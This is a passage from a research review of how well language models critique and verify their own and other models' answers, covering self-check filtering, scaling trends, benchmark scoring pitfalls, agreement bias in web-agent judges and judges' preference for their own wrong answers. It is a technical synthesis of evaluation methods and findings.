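To see whether self-critique was good enough to be useful, Luo and colleagues added it to majority voting, a standard method in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. Their self-check filter has the model judge each of its answers and discards those it calls wrong before counting the votes. To save computation, they used it only on questions where the top two answers had similar numbers of votes. The figures are for GSM8K:

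| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 answers | Majority after self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 76.3% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM-2-L | 80.7% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

Luo and colleagues describe this as an average error reduction of 9.55%. Most of that comes from PaLM-2-L, which made 16% fewer errors. The test has about 1,300 problems, so the filter added around 18 correct answers for PaLM-2-L, seven for ChatGPT and five for GPT-4. The two smaller gains could easily be chance. Voting alone had already helped far more. Voting and self-critique both remove mistakes that the model makes only some of the time, so voting left fewer for the filter to find.

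### Base models that filter their own answers

Song and colleagues tested 21 base models from six families on all of the roughly 1,300 GSM8K test problems. Each model answered every problem 128 times and checked each of its answers once, not just the difficult ones. The study used base models because later training could distort the comparison between sizes.

They tried several ways of checking. In the one that gave the clearest trend with size, the model wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10, and the filter kept answers that scored at least 8. These are the results for two families, with the absolute gap in percentage points and the relative gap as a share of the room for improvement:

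| Model | Accuracy without checking | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
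| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap rises with model size in both families, apart from a dip at Qwen-1.5 7B. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap, though they expect that amount to differ between families. The absolute gap shows no such trend. A Qwen-1.5 model with 72 billion parameters gained hardly more from checking itself than one with 4 billion.

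Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B improved their answers by checking them with a simple method, in which the critic writes no reasoning and the filter ranks answers by how much probability the model gives to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B up to 2.3. With step-by-step scoring, both gained less than one point. Song and colleagues list both models, along with Qwen-1.5 0.5B, as examples of the smallest models being unable to improve their answers by checking them, but this is true only of Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Very small models may therefore have had some ability to recognise their errors but been unable to explain them in writing.

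### Why the relative and absolute gaps disagree

The absolute gap depends on how many right and wrong answers there are to separate. By the earlier formula for verifier gain, it is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy without checking. This product is largest at 50% accuracy. The Qwen-1.5 models pass that point at 4 billion parameters, so beyond that size a larger model has to be a better critic to keep the same absolute gap. The Llama-2 models stayed below 50% accuracy, rising from 12% at 7 billion parameters to 48% at 70 billion, and their absolute gap grew from 0.3 to 3.4 points.

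The relative gap removes the effect of having few errors left, but it can overstate large models' gains because it is an average over questions. Suppose 127 of a model's 128 answers to a question are right, and the filter removes the wrong one. The relative gap on that question is 100%, although accuracy rises by less than one point. If the filter raises accuracy on another question from 50% to 60%, the relative gap is only 20%. Large models have more questions that they almost always get right, and a few lucky rejections on those can raise the average considerably. This is probably why the relative gap for Qwen-1.5 72B is 15%, even though filtering removed only 2.5 of its 25.4 points of error, or about 10%.

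The absolute gap is more useful for deciding whether to have a model check its own work, because it measures how much better the answers will be. The 37-model study by Lu and colleagues, which seems at first to conflict with the rising trend here, also reports an absolute measure.

Neither gap directly shows whether larger models are better judges. As explained earlier, the relative gap can grow just because the generator has improved. A fairer comparison uses odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. With a and f again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that the critic accepts,

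odds after filtering = (a / f) × odds before filtering

Dividing the odds that an answer is right after filtering by the odds before filtering gives how many times more likely the critic is to accept a right answer than a wrong one, regardless of the generator's accuracy. For the Qwen-1.5 models, Song and colleagues' figures give a ratio of about 1.00 at 0.5 billion parameters, between 1.08 and 1.09 from 4 to 32 billion, and 1.14 at 72 billion. The ratio rises from 1.03 to 1.16 for Qwen-2 and from 1.02 to 1.15 for Llama-2.

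So the larger models seem to have been better judges of their own answers, and the rise in the relative gap is not due only to better generators. But they were still poor judges, since even the best was only about 16% more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. These ratios are rough because they treat all the answers as one pool, while Song and colleagues filtered the answers to each question separately. Pooling makes the models look somewhat worse at choosing between answers to the same question than they were, and the error may vary with model size.

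### When the trend disappears

Whether the gain rises with model size depends on how the model checks its answers. When Song and colleagues ranked answers by the probability of the word "Correct" and kept only the highest-ranked answers to each question, Qwen-1.5 7B gained 7.4 points, the 14B model lost 5.6, and the 72B model gained 4.8. From these results alone, size could appear to have no consistent effect. The trend was steadier with step-by-step scoring, and in the Qwen-1.5 family it mostly held when the team increased or decreased the randomness of the sampling.

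A single method also shows only part of what a model can detect. Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three methods used alone, but 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The methods often disagreed about which answers were wrong, so a small gap may reflect the method's limits as well as the model's.

The trend was also much weaker in post-trained models, the kind that people use. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5-Chat, Qwen-2.5-Instruct and Llama-2-Chat, and the relative gap rose steadily with size only in Llama-2-Chat, which has just three models. The researchers suggest that later training introduces other differences between models, and that some developers already train their models on answers the models have filtered themselves, which may leave less to gain from further self-checking. The evidence that larger models benefit more from checking themselves comes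 mainly from base models.

Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answer questions, check their own answers and train on the ones that passed, then repeated the cycle. The absolute gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. The models' answers also became less varied. When a 7-billion-parameter model made many attempts at a question, the chance that at least one was right fell from round to round.

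A likely reason is that the filter lets through wrong answers that the model judges to be correct, and training then makes the model give them more often. To test this, the team replaced the critic with an answer key, and the loss of variety disappeared. When they used the larger 72-billion-parameter model as the critic instead, the loss remained, because that model also accepted some wrong answers.

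### What the grid adds

In Song and colleagues' grids, the gain rose with the critic's training compute and fell with the generator's. This helps explain why the absolute gap for self-critique stayed flat. For the Qwen models, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps for stronger generators to errors that are harder to detect. That is probably part of the reason, and Zhou and colleagues' catch rates are good evidence for it. But these grids report absolute gaps, which also shrink just because a strong generator makes fewer errors, so we can't use them to separate the two effects.

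Some pairs in which a small model checked a large one gave no improvement, so this cheaper approach has limits.

### Can a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model can?

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models as critics of 3,825 answers to questions in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, coding and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. (Luo and colleagues have a different benchmark with the same name.) The answers came from eight models in the GPT, Llama-2 and Vicuna families. Larger critics usually did better. The Llama-2 chat models scored 42, 48 and 60 out of 100 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The base versions were less regular, scoring 41, 32 and 52.

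In their results section, Lin and colleagues report that some weaker critics judged a strong model's answers about as well as the strong model itself did, or better. This compares critics in the same column of the grid, so it is evidence about whether a strong model is the best judge of its own work, but not about how well weak models judge themselves. In their abstract, they write more broadly that weaker models can surpass stronger ones "in their self-critique". This is easy to misread as a claim that mid-sized models judge their own answers better than larger models judge theirs, which would contradict the trend in mathematics.

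Such a comparison is a good way to look for a self-critique deficit, because both critics judge the same answers. If a weaker critic catches errors missed by the model that wrote the answers, that model may have a blind spot. But the scoring makes this result hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of wrong answers that the critic catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. About 51.6% of the benchmark's answers were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would score 68, because it would catch every error and 51.6% of its rejections would be justified. When the critics had worked examples in their prompts, only GPT-4 scored higher than 68, with 86.

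A weaker model can therefore match a stronger one on this measure by rejecting more answers. Small changes to the prompt can also affect how often a model rejects answers. When Lin and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B for only a verdict, it rejected 22% of the answers. When they also asked for an analysis, it rejected under 5%, and its score fell from 41 to 12. Showing that a weaker critic has a real advantage over the model that wrote the answers would require knowing how many correct answers each one rejects.

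A critic's F1 scores on different generators are also hard to compare, because they depend on how many of the answers are wrong. If only a quarter of a strong generator's answers are wrong, a critic that rejects every answer scores 40 instead of 68. A critic may therefore score lower on its own answers than on a weak model's just because fewer of its own are wrong. Lin and colleagues found that weak models' answers were easier to judge and suggest that their errors are more obvious, but some of the difference may come from weak models giving more wrong answers.

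### Judging a critique by the correction it leads to

Tang and colleagues used a different test in *RealCritic*. A model reads an answer, writes a critique and then gives a corrected answer, and only the correction counts. For cross-critique, the starting answers are a fixed set from other models, half of them right. The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of questions:

| Model | Own first answers | Own answers after self-critique | Others' answers after critique (50% before) |
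|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Five of the six models made their own answers worse on average, and all six improved the answers of others. Tang and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes from one family, so this doesn't show an effect of scale. It also isn't clear evidence of a large self-critique deficit, because the models began with 56% to 68% of their own answers correct, so they had more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix than they did with others' answers.

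A model could also improve other models' answers without finding any flaws, by ignoring each answer and solving the problem itself. Tang and colleagues designed their prompt and checks to discourage this. A model that did it anyway would score about as well as it did on its own first answers, but four of the six models scored lower. Qwen2.5-72B got 64.0% right when it answered from scratch and only 57.2% when it started from another model's answer. For these four models, seeing another model's answer seems to have hurt more than it helped, so their gains are weak evidence that they can find other models' mistakes.

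For each of the five models that got worse with self-critique, most of the loss in accuracy came from two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA and MMLU-STEM, which test specialised scientific and technical knowledge. Their accuracy on the mathematics sets usually changed by less than three points in either direction.

The exception is o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Tang and colleagues see its 3.3-point gain as a sign that such training helps with self-critique. However, its largest gains were on two sets where its first answers had been unusually poor. On ARC, a set of school science questions, self-critique raised its score from 68% to 88%, while the other models started at 87% or higher. On College Math, its score rose from 20% to 44%, about where the other models had started. On the remaining six sets, it lost about three points on average, gaining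 in mathematics but losing 23 and 28 points on the same two multiple-choice sets where the other models lost points.

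## Does the self-checking deficit widen with size?

The broadest evidence, from Lu and colleagues, suggests that the deficit widens with size. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers and slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families. But better models also make errors that are harder for any critic to catch, and the study did not separate this from the effect of a model checking its own work. Two other experiments make it possible to roughly separate the two effects. Once they are separated, almost no deficit remains in the experiment with web agents, while a clear deficit remains in the one with medical images. Neither experiment shows how the deficit changes with size.

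### How 37 models judged themselves and each other

The main results come from 21 post-trained models: seven from Qwen2.5, six from Qwen3, four from Llama 3 and four from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models are not a fully independent family, because they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its much larger R1 model. The other 16 models are base models, which the team used mainly to study the effect of post-training.

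Each model answered questions from nine benchmarks. Three were artificial: 3-SAT formulas, Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, and multiplication of four-by-four matrices. GSM8K and AIME (a competition for strong high-school students) tested mathematics, and the other four tested common sense and specialised knowledge. The models then judged the answers using a prompt that described the critic as a teacher marking a student's work, so it never told a model checking its own answer that the answer was its own.

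Lu and colleagues averaged each critic's results separately for itself, the rest of its family and other families. Larger critics gave more accurate verdicts and rejected fewer right answers. The false acceptance rate was less regular, though it often rose with parameter count. The pattern was clearer when the team ranked critics by how well they solved the problems themselves:

| Whose answers | False acceptance rate among better solvers | Verifier gain among better solvers |
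|---|---|---|
| The critic's own | Higher | No higher, and the smallest of the three |
| Rest of its family | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Other families | Slightly lower | Higher, and the largest of the three |

Models in the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that as models get stronger, they get worse at critiquing their own answers and better at critiquing those of other families.

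The team's rule for discarding outputs could affect the comparison. They limited each output to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) and discarded any that contained no final answer in the requested format. When a reasoning model reached the limit before answering a hard problem, they therefore excluded that attempt instead of counting it as wrong. This probably raised the measured accuracy of models that reason at length and removed some of the cases where they had visible difficulty.

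### Are critics lenient towards answers like their own?

Lu and colleagues suspect that critics favour solutions that resemble what they would have written. To test this, they took the three smallest post-trained models from each family and measured how similar each pair's solutions were. They used a separate program to convert every solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the two models' embeddings for the same problems.

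Critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both in the 24 pairs within families and in the 108 pairs across families. The verifier gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

The apparent effect of similarity could be due to model strength. Strong models solve many of the same problems, and correct solutions to a problem tend to look alike, so a strong critic and a strong generator would count as similar. The critic would also miss many of the generator's errors, because strong generators make subtle ones.

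A second analysis in the paper's appendix partly answers this objection. It measures similarity by how much probability the critic assigns to the generator's text, then subtracts each generator's average across all critics. The team did this because some models write more predictable text than others. But the subtraction also means that the analysis mostly compares different critics on the same generator's answers, so generator strength can explain little of the result. Critics still accepted more wrong answers when similarity was higher, and the gain across families still fell. (Within families it rose very slightly.)

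This is the study's best evidence for a real bias, although differences between critics could also explain it. A critic that finds most models' text predictable might also accept most answers. The largest of the 12 models had 14 billion parameters, and the analysis left out self-critique, so it cannot show whether any bias towards a model's own answers grows with size.

### Before and after reasoning training

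A base model and its post-trained version have the same number of parameters, so comparing them shows what post-training does at a fixed size. Lu and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, whose post-training included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Problem-solving accuracy rose by an average of 8.2% in Qwen2.5 and 35.4% in Qwen3.

After post-training, models in both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, even though they rejected fewer right answers. Qwen3 models also gained less from checking others in their family. Both families became better at checking answers from other families, and Qwen3 improved more.

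The comparison is uneven, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that reasoning training causes a self-critique deficit. When a post-trained model checks itself, both the critic and the generator have changed, but when it checks other families, most of the generators are the same as before. The new generator makes fewer errors, and probably subtler ones. Base models are also less used to following instructions about how to answer, so some of their mistakes may be crude and easy to catch.

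The "other families" also differ slightly before and after post-training, because Lu and colleagues count base and post-trained versions as separate families. A Qwen3 base model's other families include the six strong post-trained Qwen3 models, while a post-trained Qwen3 model's include the five weak base models. These models make up about a sixth of the generators in each case, and the difference gives the post-trained critics more errors to remove.

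A fairer test would give the base critic and the post-trained critic the same answers from the post-trained model. If the post-trained critic caught fewer of the errors in those answers, or improved less on them than on equally hard errors from other model families, post-training would have created a blind spot. The team had every model judge every other, so they have the verdicts needed for this test, but they report only the averages.

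Training can also improve self-critique. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares training a model to solve problems with training it to check its own solutions. It reports that after training in checking, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately. They also became better at judging other models' solutions, which they had not practised. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training in checking made the model's checks more useful than training in solving did. If reasoning training harms self-critique, the cause may therefore be what developers reward rather than a limit on what a model of a given size can learn.

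### Why an earlier study found rising gains

Song and colleagues found that the benefit of self-critique grows with training compute, which seems to contradict a study in which stronger models gain nothing. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Song and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main analysis | Base | Post-trained |
| Newest Qwen family | Qwen-2.5 | Qwen3 |
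| Main tasks | Mathematics | Nine benchmarks, of which four test common sense or knowledge |
| Measure of scale | Pre-training compute | Parameters and solving accuracy |
| Measure that rose with scale | Relative gap | None for self-critique |
| Absolute gain from self-critique | No clear trend | No increase among better solvers |

Most of the conflict between the two studies disappears when they are compared on the same measure. The earlier study found a rising trend in the relative gap, while verifier gain is an absolute measure. On the absolute measure, neither study found that self-critique helps more as models grow.

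The kind of model also matters, since the earlier trend was much weaker in post-trained models. Lu and colleagues stress the age of the models, noting that in their data the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families still gain more from self-critique than Qwen3 and DeepSeek do. The choice of tasks probably adds to the difference, because checking rarely helps with factual questions, which lower an average over nine benchmarks.

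Two results still seem to disagree, but they can both be true. In the base models, the share of right answers accepted, divided by the share of wrong answers accepted, rose slightly with size, which suggests better judgement. In the newer study, however, better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers, which suggests the opposite. Suppose a small model accepts 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and a larger model accepts 95% and 80%. The larger model accepts more of both, but the ratio still improves from 1.14 to 1.19 because its acceptance of right answers increases proportionally more.

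### Models that check themselves while solving

Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains in Qwen3 and DeepSeek may be tiny because these models already check their work as they solve a problem, leaving little for a second pass to find. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

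The difference is too large to come from the choice of words on the list, but counting phrases measures how a model writes, not how often it finds a mistake. A solution is counted even if "wait" appears only because the problem is about someone waiting. The comparison also covers just four model families, and the two that check themselves are newer and better at solving problems. Any other feature those two share would fit the data equally well.

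Two further results suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Post-training reduced the gain from self-critique in Qwen2.5 too, even though post-trained Qwen2.5 models almost never use these phrases. Zhou and colleagues also found that Qwen3-32B's errors were very hard to catch even in its non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning where most of this checking takes place.

If a model removes its obvious errors while solving, the remaining errors should be hard for every critic to find, including critics from other families. That would make the model a strong generator without making it blind to its own mistakes. If critics instead favour answers like their own, an equally capable critic from another family should catch errors that the model itself misses. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing different critics on the same model's answers. Lu and colleagues average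 each critic's results over many generators, which hides this comparison.

### How much comes from stronger generators?

Lu and colleagues report no adjustment for generator strength in their main results, although it differs systematically across their three groups of answers. When Qwen3-32B checks its own answers, the generator is the largest model in its family. When it checks answers from the rest of its family, the generators are five smaller models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. When it checks answers from other families, the 15 generators include a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 1 billion.

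All six Qwen3 critics check those same 15 models. As the critic grows, changes in its results on other families therefore reflect only its own improvement, while changes in its results on itself also reflect a stronger generator. If errors become harder to catch at a faster rate than critics improve, false acceptance will rise in self-critique and fall across families. The study found this pattern, which can occur without any bias.

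The size of the effect can be estimated with the rates at which Qwen2.5-72B caught errors by a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, and a strong one, Qwen3-32B, in Zhou and colleagues' grid. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak generator is right 40% of the time and the strong one 80%, and that the critic accepts 95% of right answers from both. The formula for verifier gain then gives:

| Generator | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Verifier gain |
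|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 68% | 26.4 points |
| Strong, if its errors were as easy to catch | 80% | 68% | 12.2 points |
| Strong | 80% | 17% | 2.1 points |

The gain nearly disappears even though the critic stays the same and never checks its own answers. More than half of the drop occurs because the strong generator makes fewer errors, and the rest because its errors are harder to catch. Qwen3-32B and the critic share a developer, so shared habits may account for part of the 17%. But Zhou and colleagues found that catch rates fell as generators got stronger for nearly all of their 15 critics, in mathematics, knowledge questions and verbal reasoning. The same was true when they used two Qwen3 models in thinking mode as critics, and when they added a much larger model with 235 billion parameters.

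They also directly measured how much checking raised accuracy. With GPT-4o as the only critic, checking helped weak and medium generators most and the strongest least. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, it cut the lead of Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o raised accuracy hardly more than a smaller critic, Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised it by more than about ten points. On verbal reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B caught a larger share of the strongest generator's errors, but GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more correct answers.

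Question difficulty may add to the problem for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between question difficulty and the share of wrong answers caught by ordinary post-trained critics, but the two models in thinking mode caught more errors on easier questions. A model's own errors fall mostly on questions it finds hard, so this pattern would lower its catch rate on its own answers whether or not it is biased. The effect would be largest in reasoning models, where the gains from self-critique were smallest.

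Generator strength does not explain everything. In the DeepSeek family, larger critics accepted more wrong answers from the other models in the family. The larger critic should have had the easier job, because the largest model checks three smaller ones while the smallest checks three larger ones. This is a single trend across four models, but it is what one would expect if larger critics were more lenient or shared blind spots with the models they check.

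### A test with web agents

A small grid of AI agents gives a better idea of how much of the deficit remains when the generator's strength is taken out. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had models judge whether an agent had completed tasks on realistic copies of websites, such as buying the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, and the two Gemini models served as critics. A program with access to the state of the website decided which attempts had really succeeded. The last column applies the verifier gain formula to their figures:

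| Critic | Agent's model | Agent's success rate | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 (itself) | 47% | 47% | 90% | 13 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.0 | 33% | 63% | 84% | 20 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | 31% | 63% | 80% | 18 points |
| Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 47% | 28% | 93% | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o | 31% | 42% | 85% | 9 points |

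Gemini 2.5 caught 47% of its own failures and 63% of GPT-4o's, a gap of 16 points. Gemini 2.0 judged the same two agents, neither of which ran on it, and caught 28% and 42%, a gap of 14 points. Nearly all of Gemini 2.5's apparent self-critique deficit therefore comes from its failures being harder to spot. A critic from outside the Gemini family would make the comparison cleaner, since Gemini 2.0 may share some of its successor's tendencies.

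Andrade and colleagues also had critics from other families judge the Gemini 2.5 agent. The table shows pairs of smaller and larger critics, all judging the same attempts:

| Critic | Failures caught | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (the agent's own model) | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 88% |
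| Qwen3-235B | 47% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 83% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well on its own failures as GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen3 models, which Andrade and colleagues consider stronger than the models behind the agents. If it were especially bad at finding its own mistakes, these other models should have beaten it easily. GPT-5 did beat it, but so did GPT-5 nano, and both had the advantage of reasoning at length. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55%. In three of the four pairs, the larger critic caught considerably more failures, so size clearly helped when critics checked the same answers.

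Andrade and colleagues attribute the missed failures to a general tendency to approve of what an agent did, which they call agreement bias. This bias appeared whether or not the critic and the agent shared a model, and it was worse when the critic was weaker than the agent. They conclude that using a different model as the critic is not enough to remove it. It helped to have the critic describe how such a task is normally done before seeing the agent's attempt. This raised the share of its own failures that Gemini 2.5 caught from 47% to 71%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 90% to 84%.

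These results may understate the deficit on other tasks. The critics saw screenshots and a list of actions but not the agent's written reasoning, so a model checking its own attempts had little chance to recognise its style or to be persuaded by an argument because it reasons the same way.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found a self-checking deficit even after adjusting statistically for generator strength. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, without being told which model wrote each one. The analysis accounted for how lenient each critic was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept. Every critic was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. A critic that accepts half of other models' errors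 would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

This is much stronger evidence of a deficit than a comparison of averages, but it doesn't establish the cause. The adjustment doesn't remove the selection problem, since a critic's own errors are still all on questions that it got wrong. If a model misreads a scan, it will probably misread it again as a critic and accept any answer that fits the misreading. That may also be why the deficit is much clearer here than with the web agents, which often failed by skipping steps that a critic could notice without special knowledge. Applying the same adjustment to several sizes of one model family would show whether the effect grows with scale.

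*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested how reliably a model's verdict on its own answer indicates whether the answer is right. Across all the models tested, reliability did not rise steadily with parameter count. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was more reliable than one with 1.5 billion, but its reliability differed from that of a DeepSeek model of similar size, with 8 billion. The paper includes only a few sizes from each family, so it cannot establish a trend in either direction.

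Among recent models, the benefit of a second model is hard to separate from the benefit of a better one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026; not the Song who wrote the earlier scaling study) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and compared reviews by the same model, in a fresh session, with reviews by models from two developers. A top-tier model from another developer was not significantly better than the same model, and a lightweight one scored no higher. One review by the same model and one by the top-tier model together found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. But two reviews by the top-tier model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. The errors were also planted, so none came from a model's own misunderstanding.

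## Do larger models favour their own wrong answers?

When asked to choose between their own answer and someone else's, larger models choose their own more often, mostly because it is more often right. Several studies found that larger models also choose their own answer more often than smaller models do when it is wrong. Much of this tendency comes from the difficulty of the questions that models get wrong. Some of it remains after controlling for difficulty, and in most comparisons what remains grows with model size, though it may partly reflect how convincing large models' mistakes are.

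### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng ran this kind of test on summaries of news articles in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries over those of other models and people. They could also recognise their own summaries to some extent, and when fine-tuning changed a model's ability to do this, its self-preference changed with it. But summaries have no answer key, so a model that preferred its own summary may have been right.

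*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions whose answers a program can check. The judge model was given a question and two unlabelled answers, one of them its own, and picked the better one or called a tie. Because the order of the answers can sway a model, the researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. They counted two contradictory choices as a tie, and a choice and a tie as the choice.

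The useful cases are those in which exactly one answer is right. If the judge chooses its own right answer, its self-preference is deserved. If it chooses its own wrong answer over the right one, Chen and colleagues call the self-preference harmful. They measure how prone a judge is to this with

harmful self-preference = average over comparison models of (cases where the judge chose its own wrong answer) / (cases where only the other model was right)

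This measure is similar to a false acceptance rate on the judge's own errors, but the judge is also shown the right answer, so it can succeed by recognising that answer without finding the flaw in its own. The measure also covers only the judge's mistakes, so a model that rarely makes any can score badly on it and still be a reliable judge overall.

### Eleven judges and seven opponents

The judges were post-trained Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma-2 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each compared its answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (1,000 questions drawn from a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and MBPP+ (short Python tasks).

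Models that solved more problems favoured their own answers more, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tests. They were also more accurate judges. On MATH500, when only one answer was right and the model chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time for Qwen2.5-72B and 84% for Qwen2.5-3B.

The picture changes when the judge's own answer is the wrong one. This table shows harmful self-preference:

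| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
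| Gemma-2 9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to harmful self-preference, though they make fewer mistakes. The Qwen2.5 results fit this conclusion well. The Llama results fit it on knowledge but hardly at all on mathematics, and the Gemma results are mixed. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models differ by more than 20 points on both knowledge and code, so training can matter as much as size.

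The averages are also less reliable than they look, because they weight every opponent equally even though some of the percentages are based on only a few questions. A weak opponent seldom solves a problem that a strong judge gets wrong, which leaves few questions to compare. Qwen2.5-72B's 86.2% in mathematics is the average of 100% against five opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small.

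GPT-4o was the strongest opponent, so it should provide the most cases. Against GPT-4o alone, the trend with size largely disappears. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, harmful self-preference was 36%, 51%, 23%, 33% and 53% on mathematics, and 59%, 14%, 31%, 27% and 21% on knowledge.

The figures against weak opponents may be high because a weak model can reach the right answer through poor reasoning or, on a multiple-choice test, by luck. A judge that prefers its own coherent wrong answer to a badly argued right one has still made a mistake, but it might have made the same mistake if another model had written the coherent answer.

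### Letting the judge reason first

In these tests the judge had to reply with a single letter, which left it no room to check anything. Chen and colleagues also let five of the judges reason briefly before the verdict, and tested reasoning models that DeepSeek had built from similar Qwen and Llama models. The results for mathematics were:

| Judge | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning (DeepSeek version) |
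|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |

Short reasoning took roughly 100 to 250 tokens, and long reasoning 800 to 1,500. On code, long reasoning brought the figures for all five judges below 16%. It helped less on knowledge, where Llama-3.3-70B's figure fell only from 73% to 62%, probably because reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

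The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is better controlled, because the same model judged the same answers. Each DeepSeek model judged its own answers, so the errors changed along with the judge.

Reasoning lowered harmful self-preference but did not always remove the effect of size. With long reasoning, harmful self-preference still rose from the 7B to the 32B Qwen-based model in mathematics and on knowledge, but on code it fell from 15.7% to 5.4%. This experiment did not include Qwen2.5-72B, which had the highest figure in mathematics.

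### Stronger models overrate themselves

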